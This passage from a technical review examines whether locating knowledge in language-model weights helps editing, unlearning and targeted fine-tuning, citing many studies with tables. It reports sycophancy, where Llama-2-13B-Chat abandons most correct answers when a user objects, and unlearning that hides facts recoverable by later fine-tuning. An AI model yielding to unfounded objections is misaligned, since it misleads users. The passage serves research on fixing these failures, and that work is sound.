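Editing random layers removed far more toxicity than editing the traced layers and raised perplexity by almost the same amount, but some of this apparent advantage may have come from damage to the model. Das and colleagues found that random edits often produced degenerate text, which can score as non-toxic because it makes no sense. Edits to the traced layers scored higher on an automated rating of coherence.

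Tracing was more useful when the edit made the toxic word less likely without training a replacement. On about 100 prompts, this kind of deletion left 22.3 percent of replies toxic at traced layers and 19.4 percent at layers chosen randomly from the first 15. Traced layers had lower perplexity (102 versus 126) and slightly higher coherence. Tracing may therefore have helped limit side effects, even though it reduced toxicity less. However, the comparison was small and did not match the two sets of edits for how much they reduced toxicity.

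Editing a single fact can also cause damage that is easy to miss. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit raised the model's perplexity on its own pre-edit descriptions of the subject. By this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the other scores. Benz and colleagues found worse damage when they used ROME to make a model place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity on unrelated text rose about fiftyfold, which a rewrite score does not measure.

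### Results in newer models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each fact at its own best layer, which they found by trying them all. On WikiBio, a dataset where the fixed layer did relatively badly, accuracy in Gemma3-12B was 0.85 with the fixed layer, 0.93 with the best layer for each fact, and 0.68 with layers chosen by causal tracing. The ranking was the same in GPT-2 XL, with accuracies of 0.83, 0.89 and 0.69. They could also find a good fixed layer using a different dataset, so an editor doesn't need to search again for every new fact.

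Averaged tracing results sometimes do match the best layers to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Zeroing MLP layers ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. But the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers after the tracing effects had faded. So ablation and tracing can agree closely and still be a poor guide to editing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them, including for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict the result from Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers using averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues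 compared facts at the same layer.

Editing traced layers can still work better than editing a poor default choice of layers. In tests on Gemma3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits at traced layers succeeded slightly more often than edits at the last three layers (95.2 against 94.8 percent). Edits at traced layers also scored higher on a finer-grained test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on a finer-grained test of leaving other answers alone (17.4 against 19.8). The comparison did not include a fixed layer chosen by trial.

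Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar gap when they changed activations instead of weights. They studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters that sometimes wrote a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. In all five, layers near the end of the network usually determined the sign. Subtracting one direction from the activations there reversed 13 of 14 errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4. Phi-4's errors were at least as well localized, but it spread the decision over about 15 layers and favoured the wrong sign by a much larger margin. Redundancy can therefore make a behaviour hard to change even when researchers know where it occurs.

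Researchers in these studies had to infer where the model stored its knowledge, so a failed prediction might only mean that they had looked in the wrong place. Tests with planted knowledge can avoid this problem.

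## If we know where a fact is stored, is that the best place to train?

The place where a fact is stored is not necessarily the best place to train. Even when researchers know exactly which weights hold a fact, training other weights can work just as well to make the model stop giving that fact. Knowing the location may help more with making the loss permanent and protecting the rest of the model, but there is less evidence for that.

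To be sure where facts are stored, researchers train a small part of a model on invented facts while keeping the rest frozen. They then try to remove those facts by unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge while keeping everything else.

### Facts about invented authors

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model forget 10 percent of the 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors in the TOFU dataset and keep the rest. They first tried three published methods for finding where a model stores knowledge. Each method scored the model's value vectors, the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and the researchers trained the roughly 10 percent with the best scores. In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, training a random 10 percent gave a better balance of forgetting and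 retention than training the vectors selected by any of the three methods.

The methods might have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a controlled version.

1. Fine-tune the model on only the 90 percent of questions it should keep. This gives a reference model that has never seen the others.
2. Pick 10 percent of the value vectors at random, freeze everything else, and train the model on the questions it will later have to forget.
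3. Pick a second random 10 percent that doesn't overlap with the first.
4. Unlearn twice from the same starting point, once by training only the first set of vectors and once by training only the second.

Restoring the first set of vectors to their values before step 2 would remove the facts with no side effects, because the models before and after that step differ only in those vectors. No such edit is guaranteed to exist in the second set. Knocking out the first set by setting its vectors to zero would also remove functions the vectors already had before the facts were planted.

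To compare the two runs fairly, Lee and colleagues blended each unlearned model with the model before unlearning in steps of 5 percent, from no unlearning to full unlearning. They measured both retention and forgetting by how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest, then calculated the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. They also compared forgetting at the point where the model's general usefulness had dropped to 95 percent of its original level, so that the runs were equal on one kind of side effect.

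The table shows the areas for four unlearning objectives, where higher is better.

| Objective | Llama, planted set | Llama, other set | OLMo, planted set | OLMo, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answers less likely (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Make them less likely than in the original model (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
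| Push internal activity in a random direction (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the planted set did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and no difference had a p-value below 0.31. The result was similar on a second dataset of 2,025 invented personal records, with areas of 0.482 for the planted set and 0.473 for the other ($p = 0.44$). These tests used three to five random choices of vectors, so they could have missed a small advantage for the planted set, but probably not a large one.

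One possible explanation is that these objectives don't specify what each layer should compute, so training with them can't take advantage of a good location. To check, the researchers trained each set of vectors in the Llama model to make the output of every MLP layer match the reference model's. The second set reproduced those outputs about as well as the first.

The second set could do this by cancelling the planted facts, much as a ROME edit can override a stored fact. If a planted neuron adds 3 to the logit of an author's birthplace, a neuron in the second set that also responds to the author's name can learn to subtract 3. But the planted neuron still adds 3, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether further training would expose the planted fact.

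They also point out that they planted the facts artificially. Ordinary training changes weights throughout a model, so the result may not hold for facts learned that way.

### Personal data in 5 percent of the weights

LACUNA, a testbed released in July 2026, does test whether forgotten data comes back. It uses two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on the personal details of invented people, including email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. LACUNA sorts these people into groups and gives each group its own random 5 percent of the weights, with no overlap. When a model trained on someone's details, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. With 1 or 2 percent of the weights per group, the models memorised too little to be useful.

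The study compared four ways to unlearn the data. SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, trains the model to make the data less likely without restricting which weights change. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. AlphaEdit, which is derived from ROME, edits a few MLP layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. OracleGrad is given the true location of the data and trains only those weights, with a simple objective that raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep.

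The developers scored each weight by how much, or in what way, it had changed, and tried several scoring rules. They measured precision by AUC, which here is the probability that a weight from the true location scored higher than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance level. For each method, they reported the result from the scoring rule that worked best. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model, and its middle columns give the percentage of the answer's tokens that the model still got right.

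| Method | Precision | Data to forget | Data to keep | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |

Across both models and all four kinds of data, none of the three existing methods scored above 0.516 for precision. Yet SimNPO removed most of the email addresses. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can stop giving a fact without much change to the weights that hold it.

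However, SimNPO did far more harm to the model's general knowledge than OracleGrad did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of that knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data. OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

To see whether the data would resurface, the developers fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate group of invented people. They then counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had details leak at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the least, SimNPO somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit a great deal. AlphaEdit and MemFlex had left many of the smaller model's addresses partly intact before this fine-tuning, so some of that leakage was data that had never been removed.

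Although SimNPO's precision was near random, it was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. An imprecise method can therefore pass this test, although the test may be too mild to reveal differences between methods. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one overall, and the developers weren't sure whether this was because the erasure was better or the attack was weak.

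OracleGrad's success shows that training the true weights can work very well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their location. SimNPO uses a different objective and can change many more weights, and either difference might explain the damage to general knowledge. A direct test would use OracleGrad's objective to train a different 5 percent of the weights, like the second set in Lee and colleagues' experiment. LACUNA's four-way comparison doesn't include this test.

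### Two ways to plant a fact

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B. Some facts went into small LoRA matrices added to the model, and others into the model's own weights, which the paper calls the backbone. A localization score, computed without any information about how unlearning would turn out, distinguished the two groups of facts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981.

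The researchers then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, once through each interface, using the same data, number of steps and about 6 million trainable values each time. LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36. For only 17 facts, or 47 percent, was the interface that held the fact the better one to train.

That figure mostly reflects how many facts the researchers planted in each interface, so it doesn't mean that knowing the location is no better than tossing a coin. The paper doesn't give the split, but its other numbers imply 18 facts in each. The AUC compares every fact in one interface with every fact in the other, which makes 18 × 18 = 324 pairs, and the reported value of 0.98148 equals 318/324 to five decimal places.

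LoRA won for every fact but one, so the location matched the winner for nearly every fact planted through LoRA and almost none of those planted in the backbone. With 18 facts planted each way, there had to be 19 matches if the exception was planted in the backbone, or 17 if it was planted through LoRA. If the researchers had planted 30 facts through LoRA and 6 in the backbone, the same pattern of wins would have given 31 or 29 matches, and the location would have looked like an excellent guide to where to train.

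The size of LoRA's advantage, which averaged 0.19 on a scale of forgetting minus damage, is more informative. If it helped to train where a fact is stored, LoRA's advantage should have been larger for the facts that the localization score placed in LoRA. Assuming that a higher score points to LoRA, the correlation between score and advantage should be positive, but it was −0.23. With 36 facts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.1. That is too uncertain to show that training elsewhere is better, but it makes a strong benefit from training where the fact is stored unlikely.

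The experiment shows that one training interface can be better for almost every fact, wherever the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues similarly found that a single good layer worked for nearly every fact. But the experiment compared only two interfaces, so it can't show whether knowing a fact's location helps in choosing among the thousands of neurons within one interface.

### Scoring the planned update

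Qian and colleagues propose choosing which weights to train based on what the planned training would do to them. They calculate an Intervention Score for one group of weights at a time. In the main experiments, each group is one neuron's value vector, the same unit Lee and colleagues used.

Let $d_k$ be the change that the unlearning objective would make to group $k$ in its first step. For a small step, the effect on any loss is roughly the inner product of that loss's gradient with the change, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

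$$e_{k,q} = \nabla_k L_q \cdot d_k .$$

The researchers calculate this for four kinds of data. A rise in the loss on the forget data ($F$) is the goal. A rise on the retain data ($R$), or on protected behaviour that the retain data doesn't cover ($P$), is damage. Neutral data ($N$) shows whether the step would change the model indiscriminately. The score is

$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{e_{k,F} - \max(e_{k,R},\, e_{k,P},\, 0)}{|e_{k,N}| + \epsilon},$$

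where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the furniture shop wants its assistant to forget a former customer's phone number and can train one of two groups of two weights.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient on the phone number | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Predicted forgetting | 7 | 4 |
| Gradient on the retain data | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
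| Predicted damage to the retain data | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted damage to protected behaviour | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted change on neutral data | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 2 | 3.5 |

For group A, the predicted forgetting is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the larger of the two kinds of damage is 5, so the score is (7 − 5)/1 = 2. For group B, the score is (4 − 0.5)/1 = 3.5. B has the higher Intervention Score because its predicted damage is much smaller, even though its predicted forgetting is also smaller. Selecting weights only by how strongly they are connected with the phone number would lead to A, which has the larger gradient.

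Each prediction is the $g^\top d$ term from the earlier expansion of the loss, so unlike an ablation, the score estimates the effect of a change in the direction that training will take. But it leaves out curvature and any thresholds further along that direction. It also leaves out interactions between groups, because it scores each group alone.

Dividing by the neutral effect can also distort the ranking. Suppose a third group has a predicted forgetting of 0.1, no predicted damage and a neutral effect of 0.01. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, its score is 10, so it would rank above both A and B, even though training it would achieve only 1/40 as much forgetting as training B.

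A ranking made at the start can also go out of date as the weights change. Qian and colleagues, who test on their version of TOFU, therefore reconsider the ranking once, late in training.

1. Train the chosen groups for 160 of the 200 steps and save the model.
2. From there, run 20 more steps with the same groups, and separately with the lowest-ranked 1 percent replaced by the best groups left out.
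3. If the replacement helps by more than a preset threshold, go back to step 160 and finish the run five times, replacing 0, 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 percent of the groups. Keep the best result.
4. Otherwise, finish with the original groups.

This re-ranking couldn't have made the final result worse, because making no replacements is always one of the options and the researchers choose between the finished runs using the same measure they report. The gains were small, averaging 0.002 with NPO and 0.005 with SimNPO on their version of TOFU. In the main test with gradient difference, the objective that OracleGrad uses, re-ranking improved 6 of 12 runs and left the other 6 unchanged. It raised the average from 102.46 to 102.63 and took about 45 percent more computation.

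### Where the score won and where it did not

Qian and colleagues used their version of TOFU to compare the whole method with ten other ways of choosing groups, under both NPO and SimNPO. The method did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The largest margin was 0.298, but the margins over a random choice were only 0.005 and 0.007. The researchers also added together results from separate sets of runs, so margins this small could easily disappear.

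The random choice of groups beat seven of the other nine methods under both objectives, including one that chose groups by a storage score. It beat that method by 0.028 with NPO and 0.155 with SimNPO. Lee and colleagues similarly found that random vectors beat three localization methods on TOFU.

On LACUNA's larger model, the storage score beat the random choice instead, with 5.84 against 5.11 for NPO and 1.49 against 1.04 for SimNPO. Estimates of where a fact is stored can therefore work better than a random choice on some data and worse on other data. The whole method also did better on LACUNA, where it beat all three rivals chosen for each objective. It averaged 6.19 with NPO, ahead of the rivals by 0.43 to 0.85, and 1.78 with SimNPO, ahead by 0.50 to 0.57.

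The method did worse with gradient difference. Five of eight rivals had a higher average, the best scoring 109.7 to the method's 102.6. Most of the shortfall came from birth cities, where all eight rivals scored higher. Without birth cities, the method matched the best rival on average but scored lower in 5 of 9 runs, and in a repeat with new random seeds it trailed by 0.86.

The best groups to train also depended on the objective. One method that looks for causally important groups ranked first of ten on LACUNA with NPO but eighth with SimNPO. On TOFU, the sets that the Intervention Score picked for the two objectives shared only about a quarter of their groups. The facts were in the same weights for both objectives, so their location alone can't determine where to train.

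### Hiding a fact or erasing it

The studies measured different things, which helps reconcile their results. Lee and colleagues measured how well a model stopped giving a fact, and what else it lost, immediately after unlearning. Training any of many sets of weights can do well on those measures, because one part of the model can cancel what another part adds.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests that common unlearning methods work largely by such cancellation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the methods tested added much more suppression of the facts than they removed support for them. The unlearned models answered none of the forgotten questions correctly, but after fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten data, they recovered a substantial share of the rest.

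A better reason to expect location to matter for lasting erasure is that fine-tuning can't change a weight in a linear layer if its input is inactive on the new data, because the weight's gradient is proportional to that input's activity. Suppose the former customer's phone number depends on a neuron that fires only when that customer's name appears. If the shop removes the number by changing that neuron's value vector, the spring training on a new catalogue won't affect the change, since nothing in the catalogue makes the neuron fire. If the shop instead suppresses the number through a neuron that also responds to catalogue entries, the spring training may undo it.

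Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, turned this argument into a score that is high when unlearning mainly changes weights that are more active on the forgotten data than on the retained data. They tested it on 30 unlearned models by fine-tuning each one on a mixture of both kinds of data and measuring how much of the forgotten knowledge came back. Models with higher scores tended to recover less. The rank correlation between score and recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Without the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

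This is good evidence that the choice of weights affects whether forgetting lasts. But the score measures which data uses a weight, and a weight can hold part of a fact and also be used for much other data. The paper's own method deletes the weights most specific to the forgotten data. In a model with 14 billion parameters, it resisted relearning well, but MMLU accuracy was 67 percent, compared with 79 percent for the reference model.

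*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the clearest case of lasting removal from a known location. Its method steers biology knowledge into a small set of weights throughout pretraining, then deletes those weights. The resulting model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain the biology knowledge of an ordinary model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. The knockout worked only because training had put the knowledge in those weights and taught the rest of the model to work without them.

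Relearning tests need care because the fine-tuning can teach the facts from scratch. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that if the retained data overlaps with the forgotten data, even a model that never saw the forgotten data could learn some of it during the test. The biology experiment has a good control, a model trained on data strictly filtered to remove the biology. That model also needed 350 steps. LACUNA reduces the problem by running its test on different invented people.

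### Weights that serve several purposes

Even if we know exactly where a fact is stored, the net benefit of training there depends on what else uses the same weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with six 254-million-parameter language models trained on Wikipedia. They varied the share of training steps that used the method from *Beyond Data Filtering*, from none to all, but did not delete the biology weights afterwards. Models trained with the method for more steps had internal representations of biology that differed more from those of other subjects.

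Wybitul and colleagues then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, without specifying which weights held the biology. They compared the models at an equal level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model did. With the third, the ordinary model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error bars overlapped. Because the data, the unlearning methods and the level of forgetting were all held constant, this is strong evidence that a model's structure affects the side effects of unlearning. However, the special training may have changed more than the separation, as the researchers acknowledge.

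This could also explain some of the disagreement over location. Lee and colleagues planted their facts in vectors that the model already used for other purposes, so training the right vectors risked disrupting those uses, just as training the wrong ones did. An engineer who finds the neurons that hold a customer's phone number would still need to know what those neurons do for other customers. Ablating them would reveal some of that if the tests cover the right behaviours and no backup component compensates for the loss.

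## When does fine-tuning only selected components limit side effects?

Fine-tuning a small part of a model usually damages its other abilities less than fine-tuning the whole model. It is less clear how much this depends on choosing the right part, because a random part of the same size may preserve those abilities just as well. To show that the choice matters, researchers have to fine-tune random components too and compare the side effects, but most have compared only the gains on the trained task.

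### Unlearning facts where the model looks them up

The strongest evidence for choosing components carefully comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025), which studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or football. Earlier research suggested that models answer questions about athletes in two stages: MLPs in early layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, then later attention heads and MLPs extract it and turn it into an answer.

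To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. They compared this choice with two output-tracing methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by how much patching them changes the final answer. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate this effect faster. Output tracing mostly selected later layers, where the model extracts the fact.

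They then trained the selected components to stop the model from giving the sport of any basketball player. The loss also penalised forgetting other athletes and predicting ordinary text badly. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which should be low in the first two columns and high in the last two.

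| Components trained | Basketball players, sentence completion | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

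When attribution patching was used to select the components, the fine-tuned model never completed "plays the sport of" correctly for a basketball player, but it could still pick the right sport from a list most of the time. Training had probably disrupted one way of extracting the fact but left the fact in the residual stream, where the model could still use it to answer another question format. In support of this, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited after output tracing.

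The evidence on side effects is weaker. MMLU scores differed by less than two points across all six rows. The score stayed high when random components were trained, but that isn't evidence that they were safe to train, because the model also forgot almost nothing. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, but used the causal tracing rate for the random components. A better rate for those components might have caused more forgetting and more damage.

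The random controls were more informative when the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes instead of removing a whole sport. In multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than editing the components chosen by causal tracing or training the whole model. It also did better than editing random components or random MLPs. The choice of components therefore affected how well the edit worked, since a good edit should work in more than one question format.

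Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half to see whether the old facts would come back. Models edited at components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 percent of the lost accuracy, compared with about 20 percent for those edited at the lookup layers. But models edited at random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model performed comparably to those edited at the lookup layers. The results are therefore better evidence that causal tracing was a poor way to choose components than that the lookup layers were a uniquely good choice. On CounterFact, models recovered no more than 7 percent whichever components were edited, so the test could not distinguish between the selections.

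In another experiment, they used ablation alone, searching within each selection for individual weights to set to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged. For the same number of deleted weights, deletions in the lookup layers made the model forget best, as measured by multiple-choice questions. So the advantage of these layers did not depend on retraining them. But ablation scores usually measure a component's effect on the final answer, and an engineer who ranked components by that effect would probably have picked the extraction layers.

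### Choosing which attention heads to train

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, chose which attention heads to train by running a short trial of the training. They froze the model and learned a set of numbers that scaled each head's output up or down, with a penalty that pushed the numbers towards leaving the output unchanged. They kept the 3 percent of heads with the largest changes. Then they discarded the scaling and trained one new vector for each selected head to add to its output.

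Across three tasks in three models, the selected heads averaged 73.4 percent, and the same number of random heads averaged 69.4 percent. Heads whose outputs best distinguished right from wrong answers, according to a simple classifier, averaged 71.9 percent. The benefit varied widely by task. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2-7B scored 58.1 percent with the selected heads and 46.6 percent with random ones. On puzzles about family relationships, the 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with random heads (90.7 percent) than with the selected ones (89.7 percent).

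When Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B-Chat on the misconception questions, they also tested for side effects. The model's average accuracy on three other tests was 60.0 percent before training, 60.5 percent after training with their method, LoFiT, and 58.8 percent after LoRA. The comparison did not include randomly chosen heads. LoFiT also trains only about 12,000 parameters in a model of this size, while their LoRA adapters had 4.2 million. The model may have kept its abilities because the change was so small, regardless of which heads were trained.

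Pinpoint tuning is closer to the inference from ablation to training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* to reduce sycophancy. They asked a model a question and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B-Chat wrongly admitted a mistake almost every time and abandoned 81 percent of its correct answers.

To find the heads responsible, Chen and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a version of the prompt in which the user agreed, and measured how much less likely an apology became. About 4 percent of heads had a noticeable effect. They then mean-ablated the most influential heads one after another, and the rate of apologies fell from 100 to 18 percent. They fine-tuned only the top 64 heads. The table compares this with training all the weights and with LoRA.

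| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Correct answers kept when challenged | Reasoning (StrategyQA) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| LoRA | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |

Training the selected heads reduced sycophancy slightly more than training all the weights, without the loss in maths. The contrast was even larger in Mistral-7B, where training all the weights cut the reasoning score from 65.8 to 8.2 percent and training the selected heads raised it to 66.7. But LoRA, which did not use the selected heads, protected reasoning and maths at least as well as training those heads did, so protecting these abilities evidently didn't require finding the right heads.

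Chen and colleagues also trained random sets of 64 heads, five times. When the user objected, the model kept 74.1 percent of its correct answers on average, compared with 86.7 percent for the selected heads, so selecting heads again improved efficacy. This comparison did not include reasoning, maths or coding, but it did include accuracy before the user objected, which was 49.5 percent with random heads and 47.0 percent with the selected ones. Training only the top 32 selected heads reduced the share of answers kept to 76.8 percent, close to the result for random heads, and accuracy before the objection was still lower than with random heads, at 48.2 percent. This accuracy is a rough measure of side effects, because the training data came from some of the same question sets, but it does not suggest that training the selected heads caused fewer of them.

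The improvement also carried over poorly to another kind of sycophancy, in which users state an opinion before asking a question. The original model matched their opinion 83.5 percent of the time. Pinpoint tuning lowered this to 81.3 percent, and training all the weights lowered it to 80.7 percent. The furniture shop's customer who says that the shelf will surely hold 80 kilograms also states a view before the assistant answers, so pinpoint tuning might not stop the assistant from agreeing.

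### Circuits that move during training

All of these methods choose components before the main training begins. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether a circuit found at that point still describes the model later. They followed circuits through the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, treating each weight matrix as a component. In most runs they trained the model on a target task while also training it to maintain its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

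The researchers represent redundancy in their circuits by combining the results of two tests. They disable a connection in a normal run, and they restore it in a corrupted run. In the earlier load-rating example, where either head p or head b is enough, disabling p in a normal run changes nothing, but restoring p when both heads have corrupted outputs brings the correction back. A connection that matters only when restored is therefore part of an OR gate, in which any one input is enough. A connection that matters only when disabled is part of an AND gate, which needs all its inputs. If it matters in both tests, the inputs add up.

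They used three measures to follow the circuits.

- **Circuit distance** shows how far a circuit has moved. Each connection has an effect, which is the change in the output when the researchers replace the signal passing through it. The distance adds up the absolute changes in these effects between two points in training. If three connections go from effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 to effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7, before a rescaling that makes tasks comparable.
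- **Circuit stability** shows how consistent a circuit is across examples. The researchers find one circuit from a random fifth of the data and another from a second random fifth, then calculate the rank correlation between their connections.
- **Circuit conflict** estimates how much two tasks compete for the same components. The researchers translate both circuits into logical statements, and a solver finds the smallest set that cannot all be true together. Counting shared components would overstate the conflict when a task could use a substitute.

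The table shows the results of training all the weights of Mistral-7B. The first two tasks are skills (continuing a repeated pattern and reversing a list), and the last two involve recalling facts. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
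| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention components moved about two to three times as far as MLP components, but on at least one task, which involved choosing "he" or "she", MLP components moved slightly further. Circuits also moved when the researchers trained only on examples that the model already answered correctly, although usually less than for tasks it had not mastered.

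The distance measure adds up changes over all the connections, and Mistral-7B has thousands of attention matrices under this scheme but only 64 MLP matrices, so a larger total for attention need not mean that each attention matrix changed more. Some of the measured change could also be noise, since even before training, induction circuits from different samples of the data had a correlation of only 0.63.

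Full training shows where changes appear when every weight is free to change. Even if they appear outside the original circuit, that circuit may still be a good place to train. If only its components can change, gradient descent has to make the improvement there, and it may succeed.

### Trained circuits against random components

*Navigating by Old Maps* tested this by training 800 components from the initial circuit, about a fifth of the total, and comparing them with 800 random components that had the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both selections did better than training the whole model, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. Repeating the comparison at nine sizes from 500 to 4,000 components gave arithmetic accuracies of 0.71 to 0.76 for the circuits and 0.72 to 0.75 for the random selections.

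Accuracy on OpenBookQA, which fine-tuning was meant to preserve, was 0.24 to 0.27 for both. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. With scores that low, the comparison was unlikely to show a difference in side effects even if one existed. The comparison is much better evidence about efficacy, where the equal-sized random control makes it fair.

The researchers suggest that localization looked successful in earlier work because most tests involved factual knowledge. They think MLPs hold most of this knowledge and change little during training, so a circuit found before training is still a fair guide afterward. To test this, they made models unlearn either the skill of induction or the biology knowledge in WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology.

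| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit's advantage over random components was larger for biology than for induction, as predicted, but small for both. For biology it was 0.020 in forgetting and 0.016 in retained accuracy, compared with 0.003 and 0.008 for induction. One pair of tasks isn't enough to show that the difference between knowledge and skills caused this gap.

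Other results fit the explanation poorly. Lee and colleagues planted facts in known MLP vectors and found no clear benefit from training those vectors during unlearning. Guo and colleagues also worked with facts, but the components selected by output tracing did worse than the lookup layers. LoFiT and pinpoint tuning both got better results from selected attention heads than from random ones, and resisting an unfounded objection isn't fact recall. A more modest conclusion is that circuits can change during training, and that how well a selection works depends on both the task and the selection method.

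If the initial circuit is out of date, researchers could try to predict the later one. *Navigating by Old Maps* fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the finished model, and then started again from the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. Accuracy improved on both the target task and OpenBookQA. This shows that a better choice of components exists, but finding it this way requires fine-tuning the whole model first. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) avoids this by predicting from the original weights which components will matter after training, and choosing components this way worked better than choosing them by their current importance. The Intervention Score similarly rates weights by what the planned training would do to them.

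Side effects can also depend on which layers are trained. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trained adapters in only some layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For procedural reasoning, adapters in the middle layers transferred best to new problems, while adapters in the late layers kept the change most contained. These patterns largely held when the researchers matched the adapters for capacity, though they used only three random seeds. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a change that generalises well and one that stays narrow.

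Freezing components marked as important for safety has not reliably preserved safety during fine-tuning. This fits the finding in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) that the weight directions most affected by safety training also carry useful learning.

### Ablation during training

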